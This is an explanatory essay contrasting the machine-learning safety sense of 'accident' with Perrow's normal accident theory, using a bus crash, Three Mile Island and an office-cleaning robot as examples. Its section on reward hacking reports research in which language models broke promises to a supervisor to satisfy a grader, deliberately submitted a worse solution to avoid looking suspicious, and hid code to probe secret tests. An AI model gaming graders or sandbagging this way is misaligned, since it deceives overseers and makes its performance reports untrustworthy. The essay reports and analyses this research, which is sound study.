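# What "accident" means in machine learning safety and in organizational accident theory

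## Two research traditions and one word

In ordinary English, an accident is a harmful event that nobody intended. Two bodies of research use the word more narrowly. Social scientists and engineers who study disasters apply it to events in reactors, aircraft, ships and chemical plants. In the best-known theory in that field, by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, the accidents that matter most come from several failures that interact in ways nobody anticipated. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data or trial and error, apply the word to harmful behavior that a system's designers did not want. Writers on AI now draw on both literatures, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one kind of accident for a finding about the other.

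### The people who study disasters

The older community took shape in the 1970s, though some of its roots are in the Second World War, when human factors specialists began to fit equipment to the people who had to use it. *HRO Has Prominent History* (Roberts, 2003) says that researchers cared only about how people responded to disasters until 1978, when the British sociologist Barry Turner changed that with his book *Man-Made Disasters*. Turner had read the public inquiries into three large disasters and concluded that each had been "incubating" for years before anything visibly went wrong. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Perrow obtained transcripts about it and wrote a 45-page paper in thirty days that also covered tanker collisions, aircraft failures and chemical explosions. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984. The retrospective *Barry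 Turner* includes one safety specialist's view that Perrow had reinvented much of Turner's thinking without knowing his work. Perrow later wrote that his work and Turner's had little in common, since Turner cared about culture and he cared about structure. The field also includes engineers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) compares Perrow with the systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who examines the same features of dangerous technologies and is more hopeful about them. The members of this loose community disagree about a good deal, including how many accidents anyone could prevent.

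The two traditions do share some vocabulary. A component is a part that can work or fail on its own, such as a valve or a pump. Redundancy means having spare components or whole backup systems that take over when something fails. It does not always help. Three Mile Island lacked a backup cooling system that newer plants had to have, but Perrow judged in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the backup would probably have made no difference.

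An incident is an event that bears on safety but falls short of an accident, and the line between them is a matter of convention. For American aviation, *§ 830.2 Definitions* in the online federal regulations (eCFR) requires a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft for an event to count as an accident. An incident is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations." The thresholds are exact enough that a hospital stay of more than 48 hours makes an injury serious but a simple finger fracture does not, and dents in the aircraft's skin or a damaged wingtip don't count as substantial damage.

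A near miss is an event that could have ended in a loss but did not, through luck or because somebody caught it in time. Perrow describes one that later became notorious, at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. In September 1977 a relief valve malfunctioned there, and the reactor began to lose coolant. The operators saw pressure rising in one vessel and cut back the emergency water supply, although pressure in the reactor core was falling. The plant happened to be running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. In 1979 the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the water in the same way, and the core was damaged.

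### The people who build learning systems

Machine learning researchers began to study safety under that name in the mid-2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, established how the field uses "accident." Public discussion at the time focused on extreme scenarios, especially a machine far more intelligent than people that pursues a badly chosen goal. The six researchers did not dismiss such worries, but they thought the discussion was needlessly speculative and imprecise. They wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on with the systems they had, and they treated reducing accident risk as more or less what the public meant by "AI safety."

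The paper's running example, a fictional robot that cleans offices, helps explain the vocabulary. The designers write an objective function, a formula that scores the robot's behavior or its results, instead of specifying its movements in advance. During training, a learning program adjusts the robot's internal settings over many examples or attempts to improve the score. Engineers call the result a model. In supervised learning, the examples come with right answers, such as photographs that people have labelled as showing a mess or a clean floor. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions without being given the right answers and receives a number, called the reward. The learning program then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Deployment is the release of the trained model into real use, perhaps in a building quite unlike the ones it trained in.

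The example also shows why these researchers look for the causes of accidents in a system's design. Suppose the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot will probably knock over the vase. Its motors and learning program work as built, and the problem is what the designers left out of the reward. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but a room holds many other things the robot could damage, and listing them all may not be feasible.

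### Four questions and a bus crash

Definitions of "accident" in the two fields differ in how they settle four questions:

1. Is the accident a behavior, an event or a loss?
2. Unintended by whom?
3. In which unit does the cause lie: a model, a technical system, an organization, an industry?
4. Must the accident also be unforeseen, or blameless?

People argued over some of this long before reactors or machine learning existed. Corfield (1913), in *What Is an Accident?*, complained that Britain's workmen's compensation laws depended on the word but never defined it, so its meaning varied from case to case. The earliest definition he could find, in a standard legal commentary, was a mishap that is neither expected nor designed. An event can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

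A road crash shows why the answers matter. On the night of May 30, 2011, a Sky Express bus left Greensboro, North Carolina, for New York with 58 passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip in *Motorcoach Roadway Departure and Overturn on Interstate 95 Near Doswell, Virginia* (2012). The driver had had an opportunity for at most six and a half hours of unbroken sleep, during the daytime. Passengers saw him drink coffee and energy drinks, and one saw his head bobbing over the wheel. Another overheard him say on the phone that he was tired and had little time between trips. At about 4:55 a.m. he fell asleep. The bus drifted across the rumble strip, hit a cable barrier and rolled onto its roof. Four passengers died and 49 were injured.

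The investigation found that Sky Express had no process for checking its drivers' logbooks against the legal limits on working hours, and no way for an exhausted driver to call for a replacement. The incomplete logs that survived for this driver showed at least 85 violations, 71 of them in a single month. In April 2011 the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, had proposed to rate the company unsatisfactory, with an appeal period ending on May 28. It extended that period by ten days, and the crash happened during the extension.

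What counts as the accident here depends on whether the word means the behavior, the event or the loss. The NTSB treated the accident as an event, the bus leaving the road and overturning, and gave additional causes for the deaths: the passengers had no restraints, and the roof was too weak. If "accident" means the loss, all of these are causes of the accident, and seat belts prevent accidents rather than making them less deadly, as they do in the NTSB's usage. If it means the behavior, the accident began earlier. Survivors testified that the bus had swerved and changed speed erratically for up to an hour, according to NBC Washington's *Bus Driver to Serve 6 Years for Fatal Va Crash*. If the driver had reached Manhattan without crashing, there would have been no event and no loss, but the same behavior would have needed correction just as much, though it is debatable whether anyone should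 call it harmful.

Nobody wanted the crash, so everyone can agree that the harm was unintended. Whether the conduct that led to it was unintended depends heavily on whom one asks. The driver knew that he was tired and chose to keep going. WTKR's *Driver found guilty in deadly tour bus crash* (2012) reports that prosecutors also charged a company dispatcher, whom they accused of forcing the driver to continue after he had complained of fatigue, but later dropped the charges. If the accusation was true, the driver kept going on the dispatcher's instruction.

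With a learning system, there are more candidates for whose intentions count, and the candidates have changed since 2016. Amodei and colleagues considered the human designer's intentions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, also considers what the AI itself knows. It classifies harm that a system knowingly does against its developers' intent as misalignment, and defines accidents as cases in which people or AI systems cause harm without realizing what will follow. If the bus driver took the AI's place, the classification would depend on whether knowing that one is dangerously tired amounts to knowing the consequences, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

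The cause of the crash can be placed at almost any level. Investigators found no mechanical defect that contributed to it, so anyone who reserves "accident" for failures of a technical system must either exclude this case or count the driver as a component. The NTSB named both the driver's falling asleep and the company's neglect as the probable cause, with the regulator's weak oversight as a contributing factor. School Transportation News' *NTSB adds to calls for increased motorcoach safety* quotes the agency's chairman, Deborah Hersman, telling the press that the travelers had been failed "by the driver, the operator and the regulator." One could also look for causes in the industry as a whole. In June 2012 federal officials shut down more than two dozen similar low-fare bus operations for safety violations, which suggests that Sky Express was not unusual in its trade. Perrow liked to compare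 whole industries, and thought that shipping tended to induce errors while airlines tended to avoid them.

The same agency does not always choose the same unit of analysis. In June 2014 a Walmart truck ran into slow traffic on the New Jersey Turnpike and killed one person. Its driver had been on duty for more than thirteen and a half hours, after driving all night in his own car from Georgia to his job in Delaware. The NTSB's *Multivehicle Work Zone Crash on Interstate 95* (2015) gives the driver's fatigue and speed as the probable cause. It does not include the company in that cause, although the investigators also found that Walmart had no structured program for managing fatigue. The difference is defensible, because Walmart did cover fatigue in its training and this driver had lost sleep on his own time. But it depended on a judgment about what to expect of an employer, which investigators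 could not derive from the physical fact that the driver was asleep or nearly asleep.

A preference for one level can also be a professional habit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of disasters to AI, points out that engineers typically work with components and specifications of what each should do, and that better components do not by themselves make a system safe. An engineer with that training who looked at the Virginia crash would find a sound bus and a faulty driver, and might well investigate no further.

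In public, the word "accident" causes the most trouble over foresight and blame. After a deadly bus crash in Virginia, the driver's lawyers called it a "horrendous accident" and denied that it was criminal negligence. A judge found him guilty of four counts of involuntary manslaughter, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison said, "This wasn't an issue of chance." The appeals court held that there was ample evidence that he knew he was in no condition to drive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bus driver's convictions in deadly Va crash upheld*. Because the charge was involuntary manslaughter, the courts could convict him while accepting that he had not meant to kill anyone. Whether the crash was an accident therefore depends on whether the word means only that the harm was unintended or also that nobody was to blame.

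Safety agencies mostly take the first view. Hersman called the crash "entirely preventable," but her agency's report on it uses "accident" on nearly every page, and federal law keeps such reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. The aviation rule also has no test of fault or foresight. Some public health researchers think this usage does harm. *Injuries are not accidents* argues that the word suggests random events and so weakens the will to prevent avoidable injuries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is closer to the stricter view, since its accidents happen to developers who have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices, so the Sky Express crash would not count as one.

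Whether an accident was foreseen is also separate from whether anyone is to blame for it. A company can fail to foresee what any careful company would have foreseen, and then it is to blame. It can also foresee a danger, judge it small enough to accept, and turn out to be unlucky. Perrow called this second case a "calculated risk" accident. He gave as a reported example the launch pad fire that killed a crew of American astronauts, where the people responsible had thought such a fire possible and had accepted the risk. He also noticed that owners and managers have a stake in the label. They most like to call an event unique, an act of God for which nobody is liable. If they can't, they prefer to call it an isolated fault that has been repaired. They avoid admitting that they calculated the risk, because that makes liability easy to assign.

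## The machine learning sense: behavior the designer did not want

Amodei and colleagues defined "accident" three times in one paper, and the definitions cover slightly different cases. In the abstract, an accident is harmful, unintended behavior that can result from the "poor design" of AI systems in real use. The introduction limits the subject to machine learning and lists causes, which are specifying the wrong objective function, taking too little care over the learning process, and making other errors in implementing the machine learning. The overview of research problems gives no causes. It defines an accident as a case where a human designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system meant for that task "produced harmful and unexpected results."

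### Three wordings and some awkward cases

All three wordings count it as an accident when a robot knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box. They give different results for a mechanical fault, such as a wheel bearing that seizes and topples the robot into the vase. This is an accident under the overview's wording, because the designer had a task in mind and the result was harmful and unexpected. It is not an accident under the introduction's wording, because the objective, the training and the code were all fine. Under the abstract's wording, the answer depends on whether a competent designer would have chosen a better bearing.

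If the designers know that the robot will break a vase about once a month and sell it anyway, the definitions in the abstract and the introduction arguably still cover the breakage, because the designers don't want it. The overview's definition does not, because the breakage is expected. That definition also fits poorly when a robot breaks things while it is still learning, before anyone has deployed it. This is odd, since one of the paper's five research problems is about harm done during learning.

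Carelessness can't be a strict condition for an accident, although the introduction implies that it is. A team could write a sensible objective, train the robot carefully, and still send it into a building unlike any in its training data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" plainly covers such cases, because another of its five problems is about them.

The four questions from the bus crash get these answers:

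| Question | Abstract | Introduction | Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior, event or loss? | Behavior | Behavior | The results of a system's behavior |
| Unintended by whom? | Presumably the designers | "We," the people who build the system | A human designer |
| Where does the cause lie? | In the system's design | In the objective, the learning process or the implementation | Open |
| Unforeseen or blameless? | Neither | Neither | Unforeseen, but someone may be to blame |

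No definition in the table requires an accident to be blameless. If anything, "poor design" suggests that somebody was at fault. A company that skipped its tests and shipped a dangerous robot would have had an accident in the 2016 sense, but not under the stricter definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

These definitions take "unintended" to mean unintended by the designer, and they assume that the designer has one intention and makes the important choices. In a company, an engineer may want a slower and safer robot while a manager wants the robot on sale by Christmas. The definitions allow the manager's deadline to be the reason for the poor design, but they don't direct anyone to look for it.

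### Where in the process things go wrong

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the stage at which the builders' work failed. The objective may be wrong, it may be right but impractical to evaluate often, or it may be fine but the learning process may cause the problem. They group five research problems under these headings and illustrate each with the office-cleaning robot.

The vase example illustrates the problem of negative side effects, in which an objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world. Nobody can list every breakable thing, so designers could penalize any change to the room, but this would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing it. It works better to penalize only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

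"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing an agent's power to affect its surroundings, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. Empowerment reflects how precisely an agent can control its surroundings rather than how much it can change them. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

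A wrong objective also makes reward hacking possible, where a system scores well on the specified reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If the designers reward the robot for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If they reward it for cleaning up messes, it can make new ones. If they notice that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this last pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper also includes a real case in which researchers tried to produce a circuit that keeps time, using a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by trial and selection. They got a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

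In a hypothetical example, the robot works a 60-minute shift in an office with ten messes, all in view from the start, and each takes a minute to clean. It earns one point for each minute in which its camera shows no mess. If it cleans, it earns nothing for ten minutes and then a point a minute, for a total of 50. If it covers the camera at once, it earns 60 and cleans nothing. In general, with *T* minutes and *n* messes that take *m* minutes each, cleaning earns *T* − *nm* points and covering the camera earns *T*. The difference is *nm*, so the incentive not to clean grows with the time cleaning would take.

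The obvious repairs help only a little. The designers could cap the total reward, but Amodei and colleagues find a cap inadequate against this kind of trick. With a cap of 50 points or lower, cleaning and the trick earn the same reward, so no cap makes cleaning the better strategy. The designers could instead award one point per mess cleaned. The ten original messes are then worth 10 points, but if the robot can make a new mess in one minute and clean it in the next, it can earn another 25 in the rest of the shift. A penalty of more than 10 points for covering the camera would stop the robot from covering it, but not from pointing it at a wall.

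No part of the robot is broken, and a better learning program makes the problem worse because it will probably find the highest-scoring strategy, which is to cover the camera. A weaker program might miss that strategy, and the robot would end up cleaning the office. The covered camera is not clearly an accident by the paper's definitions, which require harm as well as unwanted behavior, since a dirty office is only a nuisance. In a hospital ward, the same behavior could spread an infection and would then count as an accident.

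The second heading, an objective that is too expensive to evaluate, contains one problem, scalable oversight. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep lost cellphones. It could get every case right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but that would make it impractical. So the designers train it on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals don't exactly match what the designers care about, which makes side effects and reward hacking more likely. One proposal is to let the learning program see the true reward only occasionally and have it learn which of the easier signals predict that reward. As a very simple first experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests showing the reward in a random tenth of the training runs on a basic control task.

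The learning process causes the remaining two problems. One is safe exploration, or how to experiment without causing harm. A robot has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some are dangerous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Fixed rules like this work when engineers know everything that can go wrong, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

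Distributional shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. A robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office or, having never encountered a pet, try to wash one with soap. A model that performs poorly in unfamiliar conditions is often as confident as before, so nobody gets a warning.

In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei gave a real example of distributional shift: Google's photo software had labeled people of color as gorillas. He attributed this to the classifier combined with training data that consisted largely of pictures of white people. Nobody was physically hurt and nothing broke, so "harmful" in this tradition has to include insult. Such an event would not count as an accident under the aviation rule.

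### Why they chose a modest word

Amodei told Conn's listeners that his work on speech recognition had led him to safety. A system could do almost as well as a person on clean recordings of unaccented American speech but terribly on accents or background noise. He found research on such failures scattered across largely unrelated fields. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers from outside machine learning who warned about machines smarter than people. He found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test, so he could learn which parts of a worry were real and try again.

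His co-author Chris Olah made a similar case when Google announced the paper. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the five problems as minor for now but important for future systems. These reasons support the paper's whole approach more than the word "accident" in particular, but the word suits that approach well. Engineers already worry about accidents with bridges and aircraft, and the word implies nothing about how intelligent the machine is or whether it means harm.

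The word "accident" also covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to the end of civilization, since Amodei and colleagues describe the debate about superintelligence as a discussion "around accidents." Amodei said in the interview that the extreme scenarios looked to him like the same problems in a much more powerful system. This breadth helped the paper's reception, because people worried about long-term risks from AI and their critics could each read it as being about their own subject. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticized those worries, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions," and Amodei reported a fairly warm response from the people who held them.

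On the day the paper came out, its co-author Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a short announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), that used "accident" more broadly. It equated preventing accidents with "ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want them to do." This wording omits harm and refers to "people" instead of the designer. Taken literally, it makes every word a speech recognizer mishears an accident. The sentence was probably just loosely written, but it is close to a definition of what researchers now call alignment, and it shows how similar accident prevention and alignment were from the start.

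### What the paper leaves outside

Amodei and colleagues list six related topics that they do not treat as accidents: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They distinguish security from abuse in a footnote. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recognition program, while abuse concerns attacks that use a system, as when a criminal trains a program to break into websites. In both cases a person intends the harm, which is roughly how later writers distinguished misuse from accidents.

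The line between accidents and fairness is much less clear, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that many of these topics overlap with its own. Amodei presented Google's photo labels as a technical failure in unfamiliar conditions, but someone who studies discrimination would ask why the training pictures were mostly of white people. The event could belong to either topic, depending on which cause a researcher meant to fix.

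The paper also names other communities that work on safety. Researchers who study cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment, had mathematically verified the collision avoidance system for American aircraft. What the paper calls the futurist community included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of very advanced AI. The paper also mentions a 2015 open letter with thousands of signatures and a 1994 proposal by Etzioni and Daniel Weld to formalize Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that robots must not harm people.

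The paper's 170 references leave out the people who study disasters. They include nothing by Perrow, Leveson or Turner, by James Reason, a British psychologist known for his work on human error, or by Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The paper does cite a chapter from a handbook of economic sociology, but the chapter concerns business networks and is cited for a statistical method, apparently by mistake. The paper also says that accidents of the kind it describes arise in almost any engineering discipline, but the only reference in that passage is to an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, one of its six authors.

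It would be unfair to call this omission negligent, because the paper was written for machine learning researchers, about problems they could work on. Still, the omission means that "accident" entered the field without the distinctions that disaster researchers had spent decades drawing, and that any resemblance to Perrow's use of the word comes from ordinary English.

### The idea before the word

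Steinhardt (2015) had described the idea a year earlier under other names, in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He used "mis-optimization" for the case in which a highly capable AI pursues too narrow a goal and harms people in the process, and he called the outcome a "mishap." He also used "near-misses" to mean possible routes to catastrophe, each unlikely but plausible, rather than events that had almost ended in a loss. He thought that finding several of these routes might point to a common cause.

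Steinhardt was also writing about present problems. He argued that machine learning lacked even ordinary engineering discipline, and gave the example of a program for recognizing names in text whose accuracy fell from 92 percent to 58 percent on superficially similar data. He also borrowed a phrase from software engineers, "Changing Anything Changes Everything," to describe systems made of several models in a row. That idea is closer to Perrow's subject than most later work in this literature, although Steinhardt used it to argue that such systems are hard to manage.

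The research agenda behind the 2015 open letter barely uses the word either. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether autonomous weapons might lead to "accidental" battles or wars, with the quotation marks in the original, and that is all. What Amodei and colleagues would call an accident appears mostly under "validity," the question of whether a system that meets its formal requirements still behaves in ways nobody wants. Russell and colleagues start from the kind of guarantee that a mathematical proof can give about a machine:

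*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ.*

Such a proof can be correct and the machine still harmful. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, as when a factory robot starts work in an office. Or the requirements ψ may be wrong, so that the machine causes harm even though it meets them exactly. Their example of a wrong requirement, from Russell's own textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can dump out its dirt and clean it up again, forever. The requirement should have been to keep the floor clean.

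The earlier agenda treats ordinary bugs separately, under "verification," which concerns whether the builders made the system correctly. Amodei and colleagues, in their introduction, count both implementation errors and wrong objectives as causes of accidents. They also describe the earlier agenda as containing a brief discussion of "AI-related accidents," a term the agenda itself does not use.

### Reward hacking in trained models

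In 2016 the examples of reward hacking were odd circuits, glitches in video games and a hypothetical robot. Researchers now find it in the most capable language models. These models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores their answers, for instance by running tests on the code they write. A model can exploit a flaw in the tests, or it can learn more generally to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that.

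Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second tendency reward-seeking and tried to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers, who work at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, changed what the models believed about the grader. They used copies saved early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

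The researchers trained two versions of each copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. They kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might not believe them there, or might recognize a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

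Then they gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late copy broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early copy, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The gap is more informative here than the individual rates because both sets of documents contain a lot about honesty, and both made the early copy break the promise much less often than it had at the start.

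The training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to documents of any kind. The researchers tested this with questions of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and with documents that set different parties against each other. Over 14 coding evaluations, later copies of the model sided more and more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, though the strength of the trend varied from one evaluation to another. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little.

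The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. Behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. Learning one kind of reward hack apparently made the model much more sensitive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which training on open reward hacking led models to misbehave on prompts unlike those in their training.

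Other companies' models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues review a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about a model that got unauthorized access to a task's correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. In one standard test setup, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated.

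These results create problems for the 2016 definitions. The overview's wording requires the results to be unexpected, but developers now expect reward hacking and look for it during training. Under that wording, reward hacking stops being an accident once developers can predict it well, which can't be what anyone intended. The other wordings avoid this problem, but it is now harder to say where in the process things went wrong. With the covered camera, a designer can point to the faulty reward, whereas a reward-seeking model may come out of training even if the grader rewarded the right behavior every time.

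The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is more varied training. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program that learned to run to the right when its designers wanted it to collect a coin. Levels with the coin somewhere else would expose that mistake. But more variety may not expose a reward-seeking model, because as long as it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it earns the same reward as a model that does what its developers want.

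## Perrow's sense: failures that interact in unanticipated ways

Perrow defines an accident by what fails and how far the damage spreads, with little reference to what the designers wanted. He set out his terms in 1984 and returned to them in the second edition of his book, *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), and in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*.

### Incidents, accidents and system accidents

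Perrow divides a technical system into four levels. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a study guide to the 1984 edition for a university course, illustrates them with a nuclear plant. A valve is a part, and a steam generator is a unit, a collection of parts that does one job. The secondary cooling system, with its steam generator, pumps and piping, is a subsystem. The whole plant is the system, which may have one or two dozen subsystems.

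An accident is a failure in a subsystem, or in the system as a whole, that damages more than one unit and either stops the system's output or reduces it so far that the plant needs prompt repairs. A failure that damages only a part or a single unit is an incident, whether or not it interrupts production. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) restates Perrow's definitions in these terms before criticizing them.

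For Perrow, an injury does not by itself make an event an accident. He counts people who work inside the system as components, so a miner is a part and a reactor operator is a subsystem. A miner's death can therefore be an incident, whereas under the American aviation rule a death is enough to make an event an accident. Perrow kept track of victims separately from this classification. He was particularly troubled about future generations, because they bear much of the risk and get none of the benefit.

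"Failure" is a broad word here too. Perrow's components include the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment, so a badly written manual or a badly placed gauge can count as a failure.

In a component failure accident, one or more components fail and the failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence." A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures." Both start with the failure of a part and can include several failures. They differ in whether designers and properly trained operators had foreseen how one failure would lead to the next.

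It can be hard to tell a system accident from a component failure accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Engineers had added the piece as a safety feature, and it did not appear on the blueprints. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, presumably because everyone knew what a blocked flow of coolant would do, though nobody seems to have anticipated the blockage itself.

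Perrow thought system accidents were uncommon. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and he estimated that 90 percent were incidents and 10 percent accidents. He thought perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That comes to between 15 and 30 a year, or at most one report in a hundred. Very few of them hurt anyone, so a system accident need not be a disaster.

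These definitions answer three of the four questions that the bus crash raised fairly clearly. An accident is an event that does damage, it doesn't have to be unintended by any particular person, and its cause lies in a technical system that includes the people who run it. A system accident must also be unanticipated. It is less clear whether it must be blameless, and Perrow's later writing added to the uncertainty.

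### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Perrow calls an interaction linear if it is part of the normal production sequence, or if it is unplanned but obvious. For example, when a crane's cable gives way above a boiler, the operator can see what will happen next. When an interaction is complex, the people in charge can't see it or can't make sense of it in time.

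*Normal Accidents* gives the example of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which was going up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up, flowed faster and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, and a spark set it off. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated, because they thought that oil vapor filled that part of the ship. In fact the heat had burst three small, nearly empty gas tanks that someone had stored just inside the door. The tanks affected the firefighters' decision only because of where they were stored, not because anyone had designed a link between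 them.

Physical closeness is one of several features that make interactions complex. Two subsystems may depend on the same component, so its failure affects both at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but a problem in one stage can then spread to the other. Operators may have to infer what is happening from indirect readings, and nobody may fully understand the underlying process.

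Complexity in this sense is different from sophistication. Perrow considers the production of fighter planes linear and universities complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Linear interactions predominate in all systems, but the systems most prone to system accidents might have 90 percent linear interactions instead of 99.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, processes can't wait, steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to get the result, and spare supplies, equipment and staff are scarce. Designers have to provide backups in advance, because people have little chance to improvise once something goes wrong. People sometimes manage to improvise anyway. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed to cool a reactor core. One failed rather quickly, but the other ran for days.

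Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of these two properties. Some of his placements are:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining |

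If part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening even if they can't stop the rest from failing. In a university, people affect one another's work in surprising ways, and Perrow thinks universities value this. But a colleague can cover for an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling, so a failure there can be hard to understand and can also spread quickly.

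This combination gives managers a problem that Perrow thought might have no solution, because it is hard to run an organization with both central control and local judgment. Fast, fixed processes need central control because only people at the top can see the whole system, while unexpected interactions need local judgment because only the operators on the spot can work out what is going on.

### Three Mile Island as four failures

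The reactor at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. In the primary loop, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat turned water in the secondary loop into steam, which drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, cushioned changes of pressure in the primary loop. Perrow attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

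1. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the secondary loop stopped. The probable cause was a false signal, which came from a leak of about a cup of water in the equipment that purified the loop. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, but the fuel kept giving off heat, because the products of fission go on decaying after the chain reaction stops.
2. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but no water got through. Two valves had been left closed after maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. An operator checked that the pumps were running. Nobody discovered the closed valves for eight minutes.
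3. Pressure in the primary loop rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it. It should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose coolant.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. It actually showed only that a signal to close had gone out. The plant had added the light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

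All of this took thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*. Any one of the failures would have been easy to handle by itself. If the main pumps alone had stopped, the emergency pumps would have taken over. If the emergency valves alone had been closed, someone would have found and opened them without the plant ever needing them. Operators can deal with a stuck relief valve by closing a second valve behind it, as they did at Davis-Besse in 1977 after about twenty minutes. A misleading light does no harm while its valve is working.

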